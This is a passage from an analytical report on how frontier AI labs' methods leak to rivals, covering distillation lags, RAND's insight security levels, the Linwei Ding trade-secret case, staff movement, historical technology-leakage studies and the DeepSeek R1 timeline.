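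The evidence so far consists of delayed releases and anonymous accounts rather than a measured increase in the lag. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model perform like models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI will have made up for part of the lost help through its own engineering.

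Analysts should have a better answer once GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are out and they can estimate how far behind each model was on its release day. GLM-5.5 may not arrive until early 2027, and K4 could slip to the middle of that year if Moonshot loses all its computing power abroad. A longer lag would be hard to interpret because the chip rule could explain it. If the lag stayed at four to eight months, and Google had also tightened its controls by then, it would mean that Chinese developers had kept pace with fewer chips and less distillation, and that distillation had probably been worth less than Washington believes.

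## What staff, stolen methods and independent work give away

A rival that distills a model learns what the model can do, but little about how its developers built it. Rivals can learn the methods by stealing them, hiring people who know them, or working them out after a new product shows what is possible.

### Methods short enough to remember

RAND calls a lab's methods "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes everything from new ways of cleaning training data to tricks that make a finished model run faster. Some take only a sentence or two to explain, while others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, which are much harder to take out of the lab.

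Dean compares how much data a thief would have to move in a month to steal a model's weights or a lab's methods. The weights come to about 2 terabytes. For methods, Dean counts a lab as secure only if it loses no more than 1 kilobyte (roughly 160 words) of the 10 most useful kilobytes of text from the past month. The first figure is two billion times the second, though Dean puts the difference at about a million times. The upload limit in the earlier example, which would delay a 10-terabyte file for 90 days, would let a kilobyte through in less than a thousandth of a second.

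A thief may not need a computer to steal a lab's methods. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American lab had fairly broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. Even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of the methods.

Dean uses the kilobyte to define security, not to measure what a rival needs. A few sentences can tell a rival which approach works, but the rival's engineers still have to write and debug the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it, although a thief could sell it to someone who has them.

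For a rival that does have them, methods could be worth several months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods triple what developers can get from a given amount of computing power each year, while the computing power that leading developers use for training grows about fivefold. Together, these make effective computing power grow about 15-fold a year. A rival that obtained a full year of the leader's new methods, but none of the extra chips, would gain:

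12 × log(3) / log(15) ≈ 4.9 months

A real theft would almost certainly gain the rival less, because the thief wouldn't get everything and the rival would have read about or discovered many of the methods anyway. But even half of that gain would be large compared with a lag of four to eight months.

### RAND's levels for protecting methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's five security levels to methods, using a review of past cases and the judgements of 20 experts who took part in a workshop in May 2025. Each "insight security level" (ISL) is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the matching level for weights. A lab has to protect its weights to a suitable level first and then add further measures:

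| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, limits on foreign travel and remote work, review of publications | Likely to change how the whole lab operates |
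| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

They list 44 attack vectors, or ways to get at a lab's methods. Six were not in RAND's earlier work on weights, and most of these involve watching or talking to people. An attacker might question former employees, draw secrets out of current ones in conversation, or read a laptop screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could succeed with several of the 44, including those that rely on exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former staff. A lab can therefore do a lot to protect its methods before it reaches the security levels that slow research.

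Some properties that make a method valuable also make it hard to protect. The best methods are often short, useful for many kinds of model and easy to explain. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, rests on an idea that someone could have learned by overhearing a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

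The experts agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Both sides generally accepted that strict measures would be expensive and that the threat was real, but they differed over whether the protection was worth it for a particular lab. The framework doesn't settle that, because it includes no estimate of the research time each level would take up or the lead it would save. It lets a lab choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

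### What people take with them

Engineers share know-how with competitors even when nobody changes jobs. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes informal networks of engineers who meet at conferences and later help each other with technical problems. In at least one industry, engineers were almost always willing to reveal their employers' proprietary know-how to people at rival firms.

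A researcher who changes jobs takes much more. Someone who has spent two years training large models knows which experiments failed, and the lab may never have written those failures down. Even a researcher who reveals nothing helps the new employer, because they won't propose approaches they have already seen fail.

Contracts and trade-secret law do little to keep methods from reaching competitors. A confidentiality agreement forbids a former employee to pass on secrets, but the former employer has to detect and prove a breach. Trade-secret law protects specific information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't cover a person's general skill and experience, or stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently. California, where several leading labs are headquartered, also doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

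The law works better against people who copy files. Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose case Toner mentioned to the Senate, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. Prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

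In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

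The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still copied files for a year and kept working at Google for months afterwards, so a well-trained spy could probably have done more. But the case provides no evidence that China gained any time. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

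American courts also have little power over a company in China that has already received stolen files. The US government can impose sanctions, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that it did so in October against five Chinese entities connected to Ding. Sanctions may make it harder for such a company to buy chips or raise money, but its engineers will still know any design they have learned from the files.

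A suit between two American labs shows how hard it is to prove that a competitor used what its new staff knew. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to their new jobs. The judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced xAI engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Knowledge may still have moved between the labs, but proving it takes evidence about the competitor's conduct, which a company rarely has.

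Labs keep suing anyway, partly because the law gives them few other ways to protect AI technology, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other. Apple accused OpenAI in July 2026 of hiring its staff to get at its technology, and OpenAI replied in November that Apple had rehired someone who spent six months at OpenAI and learned its plans. Both deny wrongdoing. Their dispute concerns consumer devices, not methods for training models, but it suggests that too many people can move for a court to sort out everything they remember. OpenAI says 400 employees have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

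Moves from the United States to China seem less common. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 people who wrote papers for DeepSeek. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

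DeepSeek therefore did not depend mainly on people returning from the United States. And time at an American university gives someone training and contacts, but not the secrets of a leading lab. Counting careers doesn't measure how much knowledge moved, however, because one well-placed person could carry Dean's kilobyte home.

### How fast technology leaked in other industries

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI labs' methods reach their competitors, but economists have tried to measure this in manufacturing. In a survey published in 1985, Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

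A year is longer than China's present lag, so if AI methods took that long to leak, Chinese developers would usually match an American model before they learned how it was made. Either AI methods leak faster than manufacturers' methods did, or Chinese developers make much of their progress through distillation and their own research, or probably both. The comparison is loose, though, because an American lab may use a method for months before it releases a model, so rivals may have had longer to learn it than the lag suggests.

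Mansfield also studied how long it takes to copy a product legally. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes data on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its money. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had.

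If a lab took 12 months to develop a new kind of AI model, an imitator would need about eight and a half months to imitate it, based on the average ratio. An imitator that started on the day the model came out would therefore be about that far behind. The gap could be much smaller if the imitator had already begun similar research, or if AI models take less time to imitate than manufactured products.

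For about one product in seven, copying cost the imitator at least as much as the innovator had spent, often because the innovator had experience that no patent or product revealed. A lab's unwritten knowledge of how to run large training jobs may protect it in the same way, until the people who have that knowledge leave.

A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to measure how ideas spread between firms and found much longer delays. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures overstate how long rivals took to learn, because a citation appears only after someone has used an idea and published the result. The difference between them still suggests that ideas spread considerably faster where researchers compete to publish first. A lab that stops publishing should therefore delay its competitors somewhat, even if its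 methods eventually leak in other ways.

### Knowing that it can be done

A competitor can learn a lot from a product without knowing how its developer made it. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. If it tests them one after another, it will find the right one in five and a half months on average. If its finished product lets a rival rule out seven of the ten, the rival will need an average of only two months. The rival can also commit more people and chips to the search, because it knows a solution exists.

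Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are the best-known recent example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use them to illustrate an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek released its version soon after OpenAI's:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning that it later uses for R1 |
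| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on its training |

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy improved with longer reasoning. It kept the training details and the model's full reasoning secret. DeepSeek released a preview 69 days later and the full R1 after 130 days. The full R1 came only 46 days after the full o1, so the choice of starting date changes the apparent lag almost threefold.

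The dates don't show how much DeepSeek learned from seeing that o1 worked. Its February paper suggests that it was already developing the necessary methods, and OpenAI's announcement may only have confirmed that DeepSeek should put more computing power into them. DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models, as the congressional committee cited by Mahmood concluded. The dates would also fit if DeepSeek had information from OpenAI's staff or stolen documents, but no public evidence shows that it did. The case shows that a strong follower can release a competing model about four months after a public demonstration, apparently without stealing the weights.

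R1 then made replication easier for other developers, because DeepSeek's paper described how to build a reasoning model and the released weights gave them something to compare their results with. Open publication also helps American labs, which can read Chinese papers too. Dean expected Chinese developers to keep sharing their methods until they came close enough to the frontier to worry about helping the United States.

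GRPO is good evidence of original Chinese work, because DeepSeek published it seven months before o1-preview and developers in many countries have since used it. In May 2024, DeepSeek also introduced a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. This new form greatly reduced the memory a model needs while generating text. Both methods save computing power, and Chinese developers have good reason to work on such savings.

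Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek trained them with about a tenth as much computing power and money. They attribute this partly to better methods, including distillation. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of $5.6 million makes the savings look larger than they were, because it covered only the final training run for V3. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

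### Which leaks strict security would also reduce

A lab that isolated its research network, vetted its staff and divided them into small teams would protect more than its weights, because some kinds of leakage would become much harder:

| How a rival learns | Protecting only the weights | Isolation, vetting and small teams |
|---|---|---|
| Copying code and documents | Little effect | Much harder |
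| Recruiting spies or bribing staff | Little effect | Harder, and each spy knows less |
| Hiring former staff | No effect | Still possible, but each person knows less |
| Seeing that a product works | No effect | No effect once the product is public |
| Reading papers and using open models | No effect | No effect unless the lab publishes less |

An isolated network would probably have stopped Ding, who copied company files to an outside account. It would do less against someone who remembers a method, which is why RAND's experts thought dividing up information was so important. At ISL4, no single insider should be able to reach the lab's full set of methods.

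Dean's numbers show how far a lab would have to go to exclude spies. The forecast has about 2,000 people with access to a leading American lab's best methods in 2026, then cuts the number to 200 and later to about 100 in 2027. If each person has the same small chance c of working for a foreign state, then among n people:

chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| People with access | If 0.5 percent are compromised | If 1 percent are compromised |
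|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |

Vetting should lower the percentage, but a spy agency could concentrate on the few people who still had access. Reducing access from 2,000 people to 100 would protect a lab's methods much better, but it wouldn't make them safe. It would also cut off 1,900 people from results that could help their work, unless AI had taken over most of that work, as it has in Dean's forecast.

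Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity at the two highest levels to conflict more for methods than for weights, because protecting methods means restricting conversations, documents and travel. Separating teams would be hardest on researchers who combine ideas from several fields.

Still, a lab that accepted those restrictions would protect some of its lead even if nobody tried to steal its weights. Suppose a quarter of a rival's progress depends on the leader's work, and isolation would cut off a fifth of that help, or 5 percent of the rival's progress. The leader could then slow down by about 6 percent and keep the same lead. Isolation can't cut off all of the help, because the rival would still see the leader's products, read published papers and query public models. If it could, the leader could slow down by 25 percent.

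### Data that could separate the channels

Labs already have much of the information needed to find out which kinds of leakage matter most. For each important method, a lab could record when it first used the method, when it released a product that revealed it, and when the method first appeared in a Chinese paper or model. It could then compare how quickly Chinese developers adopted methods that outsiders can infer from a product and methods that stay hidden. If they adopted the visible methods within months but took years to adopt the hidden ones, they probably learned mainly by studying products. If they adopted both equally quickly, stolen documents and departing staff would be more likely explanations, although independent discovery would remain possible.

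Hiring records could help distinguish staff movement from theft. Researchers could check whether a rival began using a hidden method soon after hiring someone who had worked on it, and compare that with similar methods whose developers stayed at their company. They would need confidential records from both companies, or at least reliable dates from public profiles and papers.

A lab could also plant false details. RAND's ISL4 includes "canary traps", in which a company gives different groups slightly different versions of the same document and watches for which one turns up elsewhere. If a rival's code used a harmless but arbitrary number that appeared in only one team's version, the rival would almost certainly have copied it. The lab would then know which team the leak came from, and perhaps whether it came through a stolen file or someone who had left. The trap would work only for methods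 that the rival published or investigators could examine, so a rival that kept its code secret might never be caught.
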